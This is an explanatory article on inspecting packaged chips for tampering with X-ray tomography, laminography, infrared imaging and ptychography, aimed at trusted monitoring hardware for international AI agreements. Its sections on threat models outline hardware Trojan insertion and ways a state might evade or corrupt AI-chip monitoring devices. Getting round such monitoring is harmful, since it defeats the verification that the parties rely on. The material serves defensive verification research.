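# X-ray tomography and destructive imaging of packaged chips to detect tampering

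## Packaged chips, tampering and why rival states would inspect them

X-ray tomography and destructive imaging show the inside of a finished computer chip. Engineers use them to find out why a part failed or whether a competitor copied a design, and security researchers use them to check whether anyone altered a chip between design and delivery. In tomography, an inspector takes X-ray views from many angles and computes a three-dimensional image, and the chip can survive. In destructive imaging, the inspector opens the chip, removes its layers one at a time and photographs each under an electron microscope. With either method, the inspector then compares the images with a trusted record of the untampered chip. The methods have recently come up in connection with possible agreements between states to limit AI. Those states would have to rely on shared monitoring hardware, and neither side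 would trust the other's account of what is in it.

### From the package to the transistor

Most of a chip as sold is its package, the housing that protects the silicon and connects it to a circuit board. Packages vary widely in size. The one in a payment card is a thin blob of resin under the metal contacts, while the package of Intel's Granite Rapids-AP server processor measures 70 mm by 105 mm, according to the trade newsletter SemiAnalysis. Large packages are attached to the circuit board by solder balls measuring 0.5 to 0.9 mm, according to EPS (2025), the packaging society of the engineers' association IEEE.

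The package contains at least one die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. In cheaper parts, gold or copper bond wires connect the die to a metal frame; the thinner wires measure about 15 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre). In faster parts, the die lies face down on solder bumps of 75 to 150 µm. Manufacturers need finer joints when they put several dies in one package, as they do with AI chips and their memory. Semiconductor Engineering's *Bumps vs Hybrid Bonding for Advanced Packaging* describes copper microbumps 25 µm wide with a pitch, the distance from one centre to the next, of 40 µm. For the densest packages, manufacturers omit the bumps and press copper pads of 2 to 7 µm directly together. The package also has its own wiring between the dies. A roadmap from IEEE (2023) lists the narrowest lines as about 2 µm in organic material and 0.6 µm in a slab of silicon.

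The upper part of the die is metal wiring, often in more than ten layers joined by small vertical connections called vias. The transistors lie beneath the wiring, in the surface of the silicon. Manufacturers dope this silicon by adding traces of other elements that change how it conducts, and the pattern of doped regions forms the transistors.

Designers usually build chips from standard cells, ready-made blocks of a few transistors that each perform one logic function, and a die holds many copies of each. For *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues photographed four chips from successive manufacturing generations. The oldest, a 90 nm chip, had 453,850 cells in 2.09 square millimetres, so the average cell was equivalent to a square about 2 µm on a side. The newest, a 28 nm chip, had 1,467,851 cells in 0.96 square millimetres, or about 0.8 µm on a side.

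Chip generations are named in nanometres (nm, thousandths of a micrometre), but the names are a poor guide to what an inspector has to see. According to All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap*, the number has matched no measurable structure on the chip since roughly the 28 nm generation. On the IEEE roadmap cited in *2 nm process*, a "2.1 nm" chip has transistor gates 45 nm apart and metal wires 20 nm apart at their tightest. The long edge of a large package is about five million times that wire spacing, so inspectors need several instruments.

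### From layout file to finished part

Few chip designers own a factory. A design house buys some circuit blocks from other firms, designs the rest, and produces a layout file, usually in a format called GDSII, that records every shape on every layer. It sends the file to a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' designs. The foundry or a supplier uses the file to make masks, the stencils used to print each layer onto a silicon wafer with light. The foundry then builds the transistors, lays the metal over them, and sends the wafer on for cutting, packaging and testing. Shippers carry the parts between these stages and on to the buyer.

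An attacker needs to control only a small part of this process. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, list as possible attackers an interceptor who changes the file in transit, an intruder in the foundry's submission portal, and a single employee with access to intermediate files. Any of them could swap one standard cell for another from the same library. The altered file would still describe a manufacturable chip, so everyone downstream would carry on as normal. If the whole foundry were malicious, it could change almost anything, down to the doping of single transistors.

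In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues describe a contest that tested how hard it is to add malicious logic to a chip layout. Four teams, with 23 designers in total, hardened layouts for a 7 nm process, and three attackers tried to insert the extra logic. Even the best-defended layouts kept some exploitable weakness. The organisers helped the attackers by telling them which registers held sensitive data and what timing the circuit had to meet, which a real insider might have to work out from the layout. But the rules also barred the attackers from the easiest method, overwriting spare cells and filler cells (inert blocks that occupy unused space). On balance, the result seems a fair guide to what a skilled insider could do. An insider would also have suitable software, because the industry already has a standard procedure for late edits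 to a finished layout.

Someone at a packaging plant cannot change a die's transistors but can mount a different die, add a second one, or reroute the wiring around it. Criminals have made similar changes without a packaging plant. *When Organized Crime Applies Academic Results* (Ferradi, Géraud et al., 2015) examines one of about 40 forged payment cards that surfaced in 2011. The forgers had cut the chip from a stolen card, wired a second chip to it so that only the second communicated with the shop's terminal, and embedded both in the plastic of another stolen card. X-ray imaging helped reveal the arrangement.

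The final test offers little protection against tampering. Test engineers look for defects, so they check that the chip does what its designers intended. They have little reason to try the rare combination of inputs that would activate a hidden function, and if the test house is complicit in the tampering, its certificate can't be trusted.

### Kinds of tampering

Here, tampering means any deliberate departure of the finished chip from the agreed design, whether during fabrication, packaging or transport. A malicious change to the circuits themselves is a hardware Trojan. Knechtel and colleagues explain that most Trojans have a trigger, which activates under some rare condition, and a payload, which then acts, for instance by leaking a key or stopping the chip.

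Researchers also classify Trojans by what triggers them and what they do. Neither matters much to an inspector with a microscope, because an image records only shapes. In *Detecting Hardware Trojans Inserted by Untrusted Foundry using Physical Inspection*, Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues therefore sort Trojans by physical change instead. The table does the same, from the largest change to the smallest. Resolution here means the smallest separation at which two features can be told apart, which is coarser than the pixel size.

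| Class of tampering | Example | Who could do it | What the inspector must resolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped or added die | A second die between the original and its contacts | Packaging plant; anyone who handles the part in transit | Die outlines of about 1 mm and up; bond wires from about 15 µm |
| Altered package wiring | A signal line rerouted to a hidden component | Packaging plant and its suppliers | Bumps of 10–150 µm; copper pads of 2–7 µm; lines of 2 µm (organic) or 0.6 µm (silicon) |
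| Changed metal wiring on the die | A wire or via moved, removed or thinned | Anyone who can edit the layout file or masks; the foundry | Wires down to 20 nm apart on the newest chips; upper layers are coarser |
| Added or replaced cells | Working logic where the design has filler; a NOR gate in place of a NAND gate | The same people | Cells about 2 µm across at 90 nm and 0.8 µm at 28 nm, plus the much smaller vias inside them |
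| Changed doping | A transistor that no longer switches | Foundry process staff | Often no change of shape, so finer resolution alone does not help |

The sizes in the last column are minimums for the easy version of each attack. A substitute die with the same outline and bumps as the original looks right at the millimetre scale, so an inspector would have to examine its circuits to detect it. Vashistha and colleagues also mention attackers who narrow a connection so that it wears out early. The wire is still present and in the right place, so the inspector has to measure its width.

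### Counterfeits, defects and backdoors in the design

A counterfeit is a part sold as something it is not. Vashistha and colleagues list overproduction, piracy and the sale of out-of-specification parts as threats separate from Trojans. If a foundry runs extra wafers without permission and sells the chips, they will match the layout file exactly, so an inspector who compares them with it will find nothing. A tampered chip, by contrast, may come from the right factory with the right markings and paperwork. A part can also be both counterfeit and tampered with, as in the case of the forged payment cards.

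Defects cause the opposite problem, because they are real but unintended departures from the design, and they are common. The *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026), from a meeting for the US National Science Foundation, puts the rate at which defective data-centre compute chips slip past factory tests at ten or more times the industry's targets. An inspector who images enough chips will therefore find broken wires and missing vias, and must decide whether they are defects or signs of tampering. Comparing chips helps, because a change in the layout file or the masks appears at the same spot on every die printed from them, whereas a speck of dust usually spoils only one. However, a flaw in a mask also repeats, and an attacker who alters parts one by one after fabrication may leave no repeats.

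A backdoor in the agreed design is the hardest of these cases for imaging, because the chip and its reference contain the same flaw and therefore match. Academic work on Trojan detection mostly leaves this case out. Dorschel et al. and Puschner et al. both assume that the layout is clean when it leaves the design house. That is reasonable for a company that drew the layout itself and wants to check its foundry, but much less so for a state inspecting a rival's design. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recall the long-standing suspicion that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, both of which were open to public study. Their remedy, which imaging cannot replace, is for the parties to make each other justify every design choice, or to design the device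 together from scratch.

### Prover and Verifier

Training and running the largest AI models takes thousands of specialised chips, so several proposals would verify an AI agreement by checking what those chips do. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call the state whose compliance is in question the Prover and the state or body that checks it the Verifier, terms borrowed from computer security. Their options include security features built into the AI chips, taps that record a sample of the data passing between chips, and sensors that log power use. Aarne and Petrie discuss adding a small "guarantee processor" to each AI chip, which would report on what the chip does or block forbidden uses. All of these need hardware that both sides trust, and some of the proposals rely on chip imaging for part of that trust.

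The Prover has to let the device into its data centres, next to its most valuable models. Baker and colleagues warn that a tap or sensor could hide functions for espionage or sabotage. The Verifier worries about evasion. Aarne and Petrie describe three ways a state might attempt it: corrupt the manufacture of the devices, divert some to a secret data centre and tamper with them there, or tamper with them in place. Evading limits on the development of new models would require compromising a large number of devices, but forbidden uses of an existing model might take only a few, and smuggling a powerful model out of the monitored system perhaps one.

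These fears require different evidence. The Prover needs to see, before installation, that the device contains nothing beyond the agreed design. A single block of logic that nobody can explain would be grounds to refuse the device.

The Verifier must confirm that the monitoring circuit is present and works. Baker and colleagues note that a security module on the die could be a decoy with no real control over the rest of the chip, so the Verifier would have to find the module and trace the wiring around it. The evidence also becomes outdated, because the device then spends months or years in the Prover's building, so Baker and colleagues add tamper-evident enclosures and routine inspection of a random sample. Both sides also need grounds to believe that the agreed design has no backdoor.

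Which side has more reason to distrust the hardware depends on who supplies it. A Verifier that provides its own sensors can buy them from firms it trusts, so the Prover has most of the reason for suspicion. The Verifier has the most reason for suspicion when the monitoring is inside AI chips that the Prover operates and that come from suppliers the Verifier distrusts.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that the right standard is evidence of tampering, as in nuclear inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, rather than hardware that no state could ever defeat. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys countermeasures and concludes that none is sufficient alone. It recommends combining them in layers, with the strictest checks on the most critical chips.

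Most imaging research assumes weaker attackers than a treaty would face. Dorschel and colleagues consider only attackers who swap cells from a standard library, because they see no practical defence against an attacker with no restrictions. A state with a leading foundry on its own territory comes close to being that unrestricted attacker.

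## X-ray and infrared inspection through the package

An inspector who wants to use the chip afterwards has to examine it from the outside. X-rays pass through all the materials of a package, though some absorb far more than others. Infrared light passes through bare silicon but not through metal or the black resin around most cheap chips. Together, the two techniques reveal most tampering with the package but very little tampering with the transistors.

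### A single X-ray image

The simplest inspection works like a hospital X-ray. A source stands on one side of the chip and a detector on the other, and each pixel of the detector records how much of the beam got through. For X-rays of one energy, that amount is

I = I₀ · exp(−μt)

where I₀ is the intensity going in, I the intensity coming out, t the thickness of the material and μ its attenuation coefficient. The coefficient depends on the material and on the energy of the X-rays. Hubbell and Seltzer (1996), in *X-Ray Mass Attenuation Coefficients*, tabulated it for every element up to uranium, for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

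An inspector can predict what an X-ray image will show from how strongly each material absorbs the beam. At 30 keV (thousand electronvolts), a common energy for laboratory machines, a silicon die 0.3 mm thick removes about 10% of the beam. A gold bond wire of 15 µm, a twentieth as thick, removes about 55%, and a copper wire of the same size removes 14%. A 100 µm bump of tin, the main ingredient of most solder, removes 95%. The wires and bumps therefore stand out sharply, and the die appears as a faint grey rectangle behind them. Aluminium absorbs about as weakly as silicon, so aluminium bond wires are nearly invisible.

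The wiring on the die is copper too, but there is so little of it that it barely shows at high energies. One micrometre of copper removes only 1% of a 30 keV beam. Lower energies show it better, and *Nanoscale Three-Dimensional Imaging of Integrated Circuits* (2022) recommends 9.1 to 10.1 keV for copper, just above an energy at which its absorption jumps. At 10 keV, the same micrometre removes about 18%. But silicon also absorbs much more at that energy, and a die 0.7 mm thick lets through only about 0.4% of the beam. Nearly all fine X-ray images of circuits therefore come from chips that were first ground thin.

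Another weakness of a single image is that it adds up everything along the path of the beam, so the layers overlap and an inspector can't examine them separately (Holler, Guizar-Sicairos and Raabe, 2021, *State-of-the-Art High-Resolution 3D X-ray Microscopy for Imaging of Integrated Circuits*).

### Tomography, and the trouble with flat objects

Tomography separates the layers by combining views from many angles. The chip turns in the beam, the detector records an image at each angle, and a computer spreads each image back along the paths of its rays. There is material where the spread-out images all show absorption. This gives a value of μ for every voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel.

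Tomography of a small package takes only modest equipment. *Absorption and Phase-Contrast Microtomography Using Direct X-Ray Detection* (2026) used an off-the-shelf camera sensor as the detector to scan a complete amplifier chip, 2.9 mm by 2.8 mm including its pins. The scan took 300 views over half a turn, using a 35 kV X-ray tube with a thin aluminium foil in front of it to reduce beam hardening. Beam hardening occurs because the tube emits a mixture of energies and the chip absorbs the low ones first. The beam becomes more penetrating as it passes through the chip, so the formula above, which assumes a single μ, no longer holds. This produces false shading around solder and other dense parts in the reconstruction.

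Large chips are harder to scan because they are flat. A bare die 20 mm wide and 0.7 mm thick passes about 79% of a 30 keV beam face-on. Edge-on, the beam has to cross 20 mm of silicon, and only about one photon in 800 emerges, before counting any metal. Raising the energy gets more photons through but reduces the contrast of the copper. Laboratory machines also magnify by placing the object close to a tiny X-ray source and the detector far away, but a wide board needs room to rotate, so it has to sit farther from the source. Dreier and Hållstedt, who work for a maker of X-ray sources, note that this reduces both magnification and intensity, since the beam weakens with the square of the distance.

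Laminography avoids the edge-on views by tilting the axis of rotation. If the chip lies flat on a level turntable and the beam is horizontal, the beam runs through the full width of the chip at every angle. Tilting the turntable by an angle φ makes the beam cross the chip obliquely, over a distance of t/sin φ throughout the rotation, where t is the thickness. For the 0.7 mm die and a tilt of 20°, this distance is about 2 mm, and half of the beam gets through.

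Laminography loses some information about depth. Mathematically, any object is a sum of ripples of different spacings and directions. Each view records only the ripples that vary across the beam, because those that vary along it average out. To record a ripple that varies straight down through the chip, the beam would have to travel along the plane of the chip, which it never does in laminography. The missing directions fill a double cone around the perpendicular to the chip, with a half-angle equal to the tilt, φ. The cone contains 6% of all directions at a tilt of 20°, 13% at 30° and 36% at 50°. A steeper tilt shortens the beam's path through the chip but widens the cone.

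This loss matters for chips because a chip is a stack of flat layers, and the missing ripples mark where one layer ends and the next begins. In *Laminography as a tool for imaging large-size samples with high resolution*, Nikitin, Wildenberg and colleagues (2024) simulated scans of an artificial circuit at tilts from 0° to 50°. The metal layers grew "tails" that spread into the uniform material around them, most obviously at 40° and 50°, and the researchers advise staying at or below 30°. Software that favours images with sharp, simple boundaries can suppress much of the smearing, but it relies on assumptions about what a chip looks like, so an inspector looking for something that should not be there ought to be wary of it.

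### What present X-ray machines reach

Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, put the resolution of commercial tomography machines at 300 nm to 1 µm and see no great option for fast, non-destructive in-house imaging below 500 nm. Scans of whole packages are usually coarser. Dreier, Nilsson and Hållstedt (2025), in *Fast and high resolution X-ray nano tomography for failure analysis*, made a 30-second overview scan of a memory stack with 2.6 µm voxels, then scanned a selected region with 600 nm voxels to look for voids in 20 µm solder bumps. The resolution will be somewhat worse than these voxel sizes, and the figures come from the company that sells the X-ray source.

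Imaging finer detail requires more photons. *Physics-assisted Generative Adversarial Network for X-Ray Tomography* (2022) models a laboratory scan in which a block of copper 0.15 µm wide and 0.3 µm tall removes about 2% of the beam. Photons arrive at random, so a count of N fluctuates by about √N. A common threshold for a clearly visible feature is a dip five times the size of this fluctuation. For a 2% dip, the detector needs roughly 62,500 photons through that one block, summed over all the views, which takes time to collect because laboratory sources are weak.

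Fonseca and colleagues, at NIST, measured how fine a resolution a laboratory X-ray instrument can reach. They aimed the beam of an electron microscope at a thin platinum layer on the back of a chip, creating an X-ray source less than 100 nm across. The circuit was 10 µm from the source and the detector was 256 mm away, which gave a magnification of about 25,000. The chip was from the 130 nm generation and had wires 160 nm wide. To measure resolution, the researchers split the data in two, reconstructed each half independently and found the scale at which the two reconstructions stopped agreeing. This was 77 nm, and other measures gave similar values.

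Fonseca and colleagues scanned about 1,200 cubic micrometres in just over ten hours, and found that under two hours of data would have given nearly as good a result. Even at the faster rate, scanning one square millimetre of that circuit would take more than seven months. They had also ground the chip down to six circuit layers, 3.3 µm thick in total, on 8.6 µm of silicon. The instrument is impressive for failure analysis, but it does not inspect packaged chips.

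Much faster scans need a synchrotron, a ring-shaped particle accelerator the size of a large building that produces very intense X-rays. *Nano-laminography with a transmission X-ray microscope* (2025) describes a scan at one of these, the Advanced Photon Source in the United States. The setup combined laminography with an X-ray lens that projects the whole field of view onto the detector at once, and a 20° wedge under the turntable provided the tilt. It took 1,200 views of a patch of circuit 20 µm across in about one minute, and 50 nm features were visible in the result. Ptychography, which uses no image-forming lens, reaches finer resolution but has so far needed hours or days.

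The sample was an unpackaged piece of silicon measuring 2 mm by 2 mm by 0.2 mm. The team glued it along one side to a plastic film and kept the glue out of the beam, because X-rays soften the glue and the sample then moves. The scanned area was probably thinner than the stated 0.2 mm. At the 8 keV used for the scan, 0.2 mm of silicon crossed at 20° would pass fewer than one photon in 5,000, and the samples described in the paper's conclusions are 40 µm thick. The lens keeps only about 50 µm of depth in focus, so this setup cannot image a full package. Aligning the sample took much longer than scanning it, and covering the whole piece in patches of 20 µm would take 10,000 scans.

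There is some dispute over whether X-ray inspection harms a chip. *Quantum Diamond Microscopy for Non-Destructive Failure Analysis* (2025) scanned a complete iPhone chip package with a commercial X-ray machine, but did so last and classed the scan as destructive because of the radiation.

### Infrared light through the back of the die

A die mounted face down, as in most faster parts, has its plain back facing up. Silicon is opaque to visible light but becomes transparent at infrared wavelengths between 1,000 and 1,100 nm. Ordinary camera sensors still respond weakly in that range, and Huang (2023) used this in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*. He removed the infrared filter from a digital camera, attached the camera to a microscope and lit the back of the chip with 1,070 nm lamps. The light passes through the silicon, reflects off the lowest metal layer and comes back out.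 The signal is about a hundred times weaker than in visible light, so the camera needs an exposure of several seconds.

The technique works on packages that leave the back of the silicon bare. Huang names two common types. Wafer-level chip-scale packages, widespread in phones, are little more than a die with solder balls, and flip-chip ball grid arrays are used for many processors. The technique does not work on plastic-moulded chips. bunnie studios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates* acknowledges in a reply to a reader that it also fails on chips with metal on the back, which rules out processors that receive their power through the back of the silicon. An inspector must first remove any metal lid or heat sink that covers the die.

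Huang's sharpest images had about 1.1 µm per pixel, close to the limit set by the wavelength. In a 55 nm chip, they showed memory blocks, input and output circuits, and the texture of the logic between them, but not individual logic gates. By 2024 Huang had automated the microscope, which now photographs a chip in tiles 0.8 mm wide and stitches them together, taking seconds per square millimetre. He considers it feasible to count all the gates on a 130 nm chip. On a 22 nm chip, the images can only rule out extra logic larger than a couple of dozen flip-flops, the circuits that each store one bit. The back of that chip was rough, and polishing it would have given a clearer image. Designers can plan for infrared inspection, as with the Baochip-1x microcontroller, which comes in a package made for it (ghalfacree, *Andrew "bunnie" Huang Opens Crowdfunding for the Radically Open Dabao Baochip-1x*).

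X-rays show the package's solder and wires, but their contrast is poorest for the circuits on the silicon. Infrared complements them by showing how those circuits are laid out. It also works on a chip already soldered to its board. Huang emphasizes this because any courier carrying a chip to or from a synchrotron could swap it. Since infrared can inspect a chip in place, a Verifier could also use it to recheck a monitoring device that has spent a year in the Prover's building.

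### Three tampered chips

No published experiment seems to have tried all these methods on the same set of tampered parts, so they can only be compared by what each can penetrate and resolve.

If a packaging plant has hidden a second die in the package, a single X-ray image will usually expose it, because the extra die needs connections and those are normally gold, copper or solder. X-rays helped expose the forged payment cards in this way. A careful attacker might use aluminium wires, or place the die directly beneath dense parts of the original. Tomography or laminography can reveal a die beneath dense parts by separating the heights. X-ray diffraction should reveal a die with no visible wiring, because a die is a single crystal and deflects X-rays in sharply defined directions, which resin does not. *Nondestructive X-ray diffraction measurement of warpage in silicon dies* used this property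 to measure how far dies had bent inside sealed packages. Infrared is of little use here, because the metal of the first die it meets blocks the light.

If the plant replaces the original die with another of the same size, with its bumps in the same places, laboratory X-rays will probably not reveal the swap. As Huang observes, they show the size of the die and the position of its connections, but little about the transistors. If the back of the die is bare, an inspector who has an image of the right chip can use infrared to detect the swap almost at once, because a different design has its memories and logic in different places. To avoid detection, the attacker would have to reproduce the whole arrangement to within a micrometre or two, which would make the substitute more or less a modified copy of the original. Neither method works if the die is in a moulded plastic package, so the inspector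 has to open a sample.

The third chip is a modified copy with a few altered logic cells. An average cell on a 28 nm chip is 0.8 µm across, which is smaller than one pixel in Huang's images and near the resolution limit of commercial X-ray machines even without a package. Infrared might reveal added cells on a 130 nm chip, but on a 22 nm chip a couple of dozen flip-flops could go unnoticed, so a Trojan of five or ten cells could too. If an attacker only rewires existing spare cells, the image does not change, because the upper wiring is not visible in it. The instruments at NIST and the Advanced Photon Source have enough resolution for older chips, but not through a package.

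Huang proposes combining infrared imaging with an electrical self-test. Most chips contain a scan chain, a path linking their flip-flops that lets test engineers load a pattern of bits and read out what the logic does with it. A Trojan needs extra logic to fake the right answers, and if the test is complicated enough, that logic becomes large enough to show in infrared. Designers can also include spare cells in the chain, so that rewiring one disrupts the test. The idea is sound, but it requires a chip designed for it and access to the manufacturer's test patterns, which bunnie studios describes as proprietary and often impossible for users to run. Huang also calls the assurance probabilistic and has no formal proof of how much logic a given test would rule out.

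### Stacked dies and interposers

AI processors are close to the worst case for X-ray and infrared inspection. A typical one has a large processor die beside several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), all mounted on an interposer, a slab that carries the wiring between them. Each memory stack may hold eight or more dies, joined by solder bumps and copper columns that run through the silicon.

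In a single X-ray image of a stack, the bumps of every level overlap. Dreier and Hållstedt used laminography to separate them in an eight-layer stack with 20 µm bumps and 5 µm copper columns. The horizontal slices clearly showed voids inside the bumps. The vertical slices had artefacts because laminography doesn't record every viewing direction, but the alignment of the columns was still visible. An added level or a missing row of bumps would be obvious in such a scan.

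The interposer is harder to inspect. *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology* (2026) compares scans of an Nvidia P100, a processor built on a silicon interposer, at 1.28 µm and 0.7 µm, and finds significantly more detail in the finer scan. But the narrowest lines on a silicon interposer are finer than 0.7 µm, so even that scan could miss a rerouted signal. Materials of similar density and the many overlapping layers also obscure detail. The paper proposes changing the design of packages so that X-rays can inspect them, a requirement that would be worth writing into the specification of any device that two states have to trust.

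Infrared reaches the processor die if its back is bare, and at most the top die of each memory stack. A substitute die in the middle of a stack, with the right outline and connections, would pass both X-ray and infrared inspection. Higher resolution requires cutting up the stack. Slides published by NIST show a whole memory stack scanned intact at micrometre scale, but the researchers had to extract a small sample to scan a single solder bump in finer detail.

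## Ptychographic X-ray imaging of the die

The X-ray instruments described so far either cast a magnified shadow of the chip or focus the X-rays with a lens. The size of the X-ray source limits how sharp the shadow can be, and no available X-ray lens resolves structures of a few nanometres, as the physicist Mirko Holler explains in the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. In ptychography, the instrument records how the chip scatters the X-rays, and a computer calculates the chip's structure from that record, so no image-forming lens is needed.

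Holler's institute, PSI, runs the Swiss Light Source, the synchrotron where researchers made most of the chip images below. The best image has a resolution of 4 nm. The researchers usually call the method non-destructive, but this is true in a narrower sense than the term suggests.

### Recovering an image from scattered X-rays

Ptychography needs a coherent beam, one whose waves rise and fall in step across its width. In *The Naked Chip*, Levi and Aeppli (2022) compare it to light from a laser pointer rather than a bulb. Even a synchrotron produces few coherent X-rays. Before a recent upgrade, only a few percent of the output at the PSI instrument was coherent, and the instrument had to discard the rest.

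The wires and vias in a circuit scatter the beam as it passes through. The scattered waves overlap on their way to a detector several metres away, reinforcing each other in some places and cancelling in others, which produces a diffraction pattern of bright and dark speckles. More closely spaced features scatter the beam to wider angles, so the finest detail is recorded at the edge of the pattern.

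The detector counts photons, which gives the strength of the wave at each pixel but not its phase, the point it has reached in its cycle. A direct calculation would recover the circuit's structure from strength and phase together, but many different circuits fit the same pattern of strengths.

Overlapping the illuminated spots resolves this ambiguity. In an early two-dimensional experiment that Holler and colleagues describe in their 2021 review, a lens in front of the chip narrowed the beam to a spot 10 µm wide, and the chip moved about 3.5 µm between exposures. The beam therefore hit each point of the circuit about six times, each time along with a different set of neighbouring points, and a correct image must be consistent with all of the resulting patterns. The experiment collected almost 12,000 patterns over an area of 500 µm by 290 µm.

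In symbols, if P is the beam, O the circuit and r_j the position of spot j, the wave leaving the chip and the pattern at the detector are

ψ_j(r) = P(r − r_j) · O(r)  and  I_j = |F ψ_j|²

where F is the Fourier transform, which describes how a wave has spread by the time it reaches a distant detector. O records how much each point of the circuit weakens and delays the wave. The software finds P and O by repeated correction:

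1. Start with a guess for both.
2. For one spot, multiply them and compute the wave at the detector.
3. Keep the computed phases, but replace the computed strengths with the measured ones.
4. Compute the wave back to the chip, and adjust O and P to fit it.
5. Do the same for the next spot, and after the last spot start again.

*Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) used 1,000 rounds of a similar procedure for each view of a 16 nm chip.

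The resulting image shows both absorption and delay, and the delay is the much stronger signal. Deng, Hong and colleagues (2017) calculate in *Nanoscale x-ray imaging of circuit features without wafer etching* that replacing 50 nm of silicon with copper shifts the phase of a 10 keV wave by 0.029 radians but reduces its amplitude by only about 0.5%, so the phase shift is about six times larger. The delay depends on the material's electron density, so it also helps to tell one metal from another.

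As with ordinary X-rays, a single image merges all the layers. To separate them, researchers rotate the sample, scan it at hundreds or thousands of angles, and combine the images by tomography or laminography.

### Pixel size and resolution

The pixel size follows from the geometry of the instrument:

pixel size = λ · z / D

where λ is the wavelength, z the distance from chip to detector and D the width of the recorded pattern. Levi and Aeppli give a wavelength of 0.21 nm and a distance of about 7 m for the first PSI measurements. A pattern 113 mm wide then gives 0.21 nm × 7 m ÷ 113 mm = 13 nm, their target. Deng and colleagues, at the Advanced Photon Source, used a wavelength of 0.124 nm, a distance of 2.0 m and a pattern of 256 detector pixels of 0.172 mm each, or 44 mm. This gives 5.6 nm.

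A closer or wider detector therefore makes the pixels smaller, but it improves the image only if enough photons reach the detector's edge. Few do, and *Soft x-ray ptychography with SOPHIE* (2025) notes that they have to stand out clearly above the detector's noise. In Deng and colleagues' image, the edges of memory wires were about two pixels wide, which suggests a resolution of 11 nm. They had no time for the more reliable test of scanning the same area twice and comparing the results, and claimed only a resolution better than 20 nm.

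The PSI team's resolution figures are also easy to misread. Holler and colleagues state in their review that they quote half-periods, meaning the width of one line in a pattern of equal lines and gaps. A resolution of 18.9 nm therefore separates lines whose centres are about 38 nm apart. The most closely spaced wires on the newest chips are 20 nm apart, centre to centre, so an inspector needs a half-period of 10 nm or less to see them individually.

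### A pillar from an Intel processor

In 2017, a team led by Holler published *High-resolution non-destructive three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits*, which describes scans of two chips. One was a detector chip that PSI designed and had manufactured with a 110 nm process. The other was an Intel Pentium G3260, a 22 nm processor that the team bought in a shop for about $50.

The researchers removed the processor's package and cut out a cylinder of silicon and wiring about 10 µm wide, because the 6.2 keV X-rays could not pass through a whole chip edge-on. According to Levi and Aeppli, the X-rays penetrated only about 30 µm. The researchers rotated the cylinder in a beam 2 µm wide, and the scan took about a day.

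*Ptychographic x-ray tomography of integrated circuits in three dimensions with high resolution* (Robinson, 2017) reports a resolution of 35 nm for the PSI chip and 14.6 nm for the Intel chip. The image of the PSI chip matched its known design perfectly. The team had no design for the Intel chip, so it could confirm the image only by slicing the cylinders afterwards and photographing the slices under an electron microscope. The two sets of images agreed well, though the electron microscope images were of lower quality.

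The result with the PSI chip matters more for detecting tampering, despite its worse resolution, because it is a three-dimensional comparison of a finished circuit with its design. But it covered only one cylinder of a die with room for thousands, and anyone looking for a Trojan would have had to choose in advance which one to image.

### A flat chip and its layout file

In *Three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits with macro- to nanoscale zoom* (2019), Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues avoided the cutting by switching to laminography. They built a new instrument that holds the beam at 61° to the axis of rotation, a tilt of 29° as defined earlier. The sample was a chip with 16 nm FinFETs, transistors whose silicon channel is an upright fin. The die measured 2.5 mm by 2.5 mm, and the team polished its silicon down to 20 µm. At this tilt, the beam crosses about 41 µm of silicon, and roughly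 a quarter of the beam gets through.

The team first made a 300 µm by 300 µm overview at a resolution of 500 nm, then chose a disc 40 µm across and scanned it at 18.9 nm. The detailed scan took 2,872 views of 485 patterns each, or about 1.4 million patterns. It covered about 15 times the volume of the Intel cylinder, but only about 1/5,000 of the area of this small die.

The team also cut a pillar from the same chip and scanned it by tomography for comparison. The laminography scan was blurrier vertically than horizontally, as expected from the directions it misses, even after the software had used assumptions about the chip's materials to fill in the missing information. An inspector would therefore trust it more for the path of a wire than for the exact height of a via.

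In *Chip Scan*, Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues (2020) then compared the scan with the chip's layout file. They took a horizontal slice through M1, the second-lowest wiring layer, and classified each point as metal or not metal. In the portion they checked, the wires connected the same points as in the file. Comparing connections is more useful than matching shapes exactly, because real wires have rounded corners and rough edges that the layout lacks.

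They also replaced a small part of M1 in the file, not in the chip, with a fake wiring pattern, and their software found where the file and scan differed. It could also detect missing wiring. This is encouraging, but it does not establish a detection rate. The team reported no count of false positives, and a mismatched block of wiring is easier to detect than a single moved via. The inspectors also chose the change themselves, which they could not do in a real attack.

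### Burst ptychography and thick samples

For several years after 2017, the PSI team could improve its resolution by only a nanometre or two because the beam was wobbling, which blurred the diffraction patterns during long exposures. The researchers got their first clue to this when shorter exposures produced sharper patterns. In *High-resolution resolution X-ray tomography via burst ptychography*, Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues measured instabilities of 20 nm, several times the size of the detail they hoped to see.

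In burst ptychography, a fast detector takes many frames of a few milliseconds at every position. Each frame catches too few photons to be used alone, so software estimates where the beam was in each one and adds up the frames in which it was in the same place. This produces sharp patterns with enough photons, at known positions, for the same total exposure. An older method is to infer the movement from a single blurred pattern, which is a harder calculation.

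The fix consists mostly of a fast detector and software. Holler told Physics Today, in *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips*, that with enough computing power, the fix could essentially improve the resolution at any beamline that does ptychography.

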